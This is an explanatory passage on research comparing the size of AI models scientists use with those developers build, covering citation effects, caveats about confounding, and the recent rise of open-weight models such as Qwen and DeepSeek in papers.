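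In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the size of the models scientists use with the size of those developers build. They collected 1,629 foundation models and more than 500,000 papers that cite them, and used a language model to separate the papers that had used a model from those that only mentioned one. In 2015 the average model scientists used was 5.4 times larger than the average model developers were building. By 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average one scientists used. Nearly three-quarters of the new models that year had at least a billion parameters, compared with just over a quarter of those in use. Scientists also used old models, typically about three years old in chemistry and six in physics.

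Part of this gap reflects different needs. Half of the models developers built were language models, which are usually much larger than image models. But image models made up 62% of all use. Scientists often want them for tasks such as outlining cells under a microscope, which a small network can do well, so a biologist who uses a small model isn't necessarily short of computing power.

Trišović and colleagues suspect that using small models does hold scientists back somewhat. Since 2020, a paper that used a model ten times larger tended to appear in a journal with an impact factor 0.9 points higher, and to receive 1.2 times as many citations. Both figures adjust for year and field but not for the laboratory's wealth or reputation, and a famous laboratory would probably have both better computers and more citations. Large models were also fashionable in these years, which could attract citations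 whether or not the science was better. Comparing ESM-2 models of different sizes is a sounder test because little else differed between them, and in that comparison a smaller model outperformed the largest.

By 2024, when the survey ends, scientists across all fields had used models with more than 100 billion parameters fewer than 10,000 times. The survey misses scientists who ask a chatbot to write code and never cite it. Access has also changed since 2024. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, found that among papers using a single family of language models, 44% of those from 2026 used one that anyone can download, the highest share so far. Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek accounted for the recent growth, while use of the main Western ones, Llama and Mistral, fell. A laboratory without the chips to run such a model can pay to use it over the internet, so a mathematician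 or chemist no longer needs a supercomputer to try a very large one.
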